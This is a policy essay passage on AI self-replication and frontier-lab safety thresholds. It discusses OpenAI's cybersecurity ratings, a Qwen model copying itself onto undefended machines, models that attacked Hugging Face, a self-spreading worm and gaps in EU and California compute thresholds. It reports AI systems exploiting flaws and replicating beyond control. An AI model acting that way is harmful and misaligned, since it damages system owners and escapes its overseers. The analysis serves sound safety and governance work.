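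OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, and in September 2026 Astra became the first model it rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a Critical model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a model could very probably install a copy of itself on the undefended machines used in published replication tests, so OpenAI would have learned little from a separate threshold for replication. The company also keeps its models' weights on its own servers.

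The claim that these thresholds catch models earlier is much weaker. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for hacking if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in a third of its runs against a target with one simple flaw and no defences. A small model can therefore replicate on neglected machines before it reaches a threshold written for leading models.

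A high rating also does not prevent harm by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its framework in August and introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's original decisions still look reasonable. In 2024 and 2025 the tests were undemanding, and a closed model that passed them still couldn't access its own weights. But OpenAI's stated reason is now much less convincing. Researchers have since measured the whole process from break-in to working copy, and GovAI has estimated what large worms could cost. OpenAI could still argue that the harm isn't severe enough, but it would have to defend a definition of severe harm that excludes the most expensive worm in history.

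### A small replicator whose maker has no policy

Suppose a little-known company releases a model that fits on a gaming graphics card and can spread across badly protected office computers. Company thresholds apply only at companies that adopt them, and this one has no safety policy and has never tested for replication. Even if it adopted Anthropic's research threshold, the model wouldn't meet it, because it can't do much research. The model wouldn't meet the sabotage threshold either, because nobody has trusted it with anything important. OpenAI's replication category excludes spread that depends on hacking. The threshold the model would most likely meet is OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity. Guan and colleagues' worm, which ran on a similar model, exploited newly disclosed flaws without human help, and an evaluator might reasonably decide that this meets the definition.

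Laws apply more broadly, but most use computing power to decide which models to examine. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion weights would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. It could be good at replicating itself after training on far fewer. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

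The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its abilities. Of these legal routes, only this one could plausibly cover the hypothetical model. Someone would first have to notice what the model could do, and by then thousands of people might have downloaded it. The Commission could order the company to stop distributing the weights, but that wouldn't remove the copies people already had.

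Anthropic suggests that outside bodies should eventually decide which developers have to make a safety case for their systems, and should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Exempting smaller developers makes sense if the danger is superior planning, since only a few rich companies can train the best planners. But if the danger is replication, the exemption could cover developers whose models are small enough to spread. A short replication test before any open-weight release would cost much less than a full safety case.
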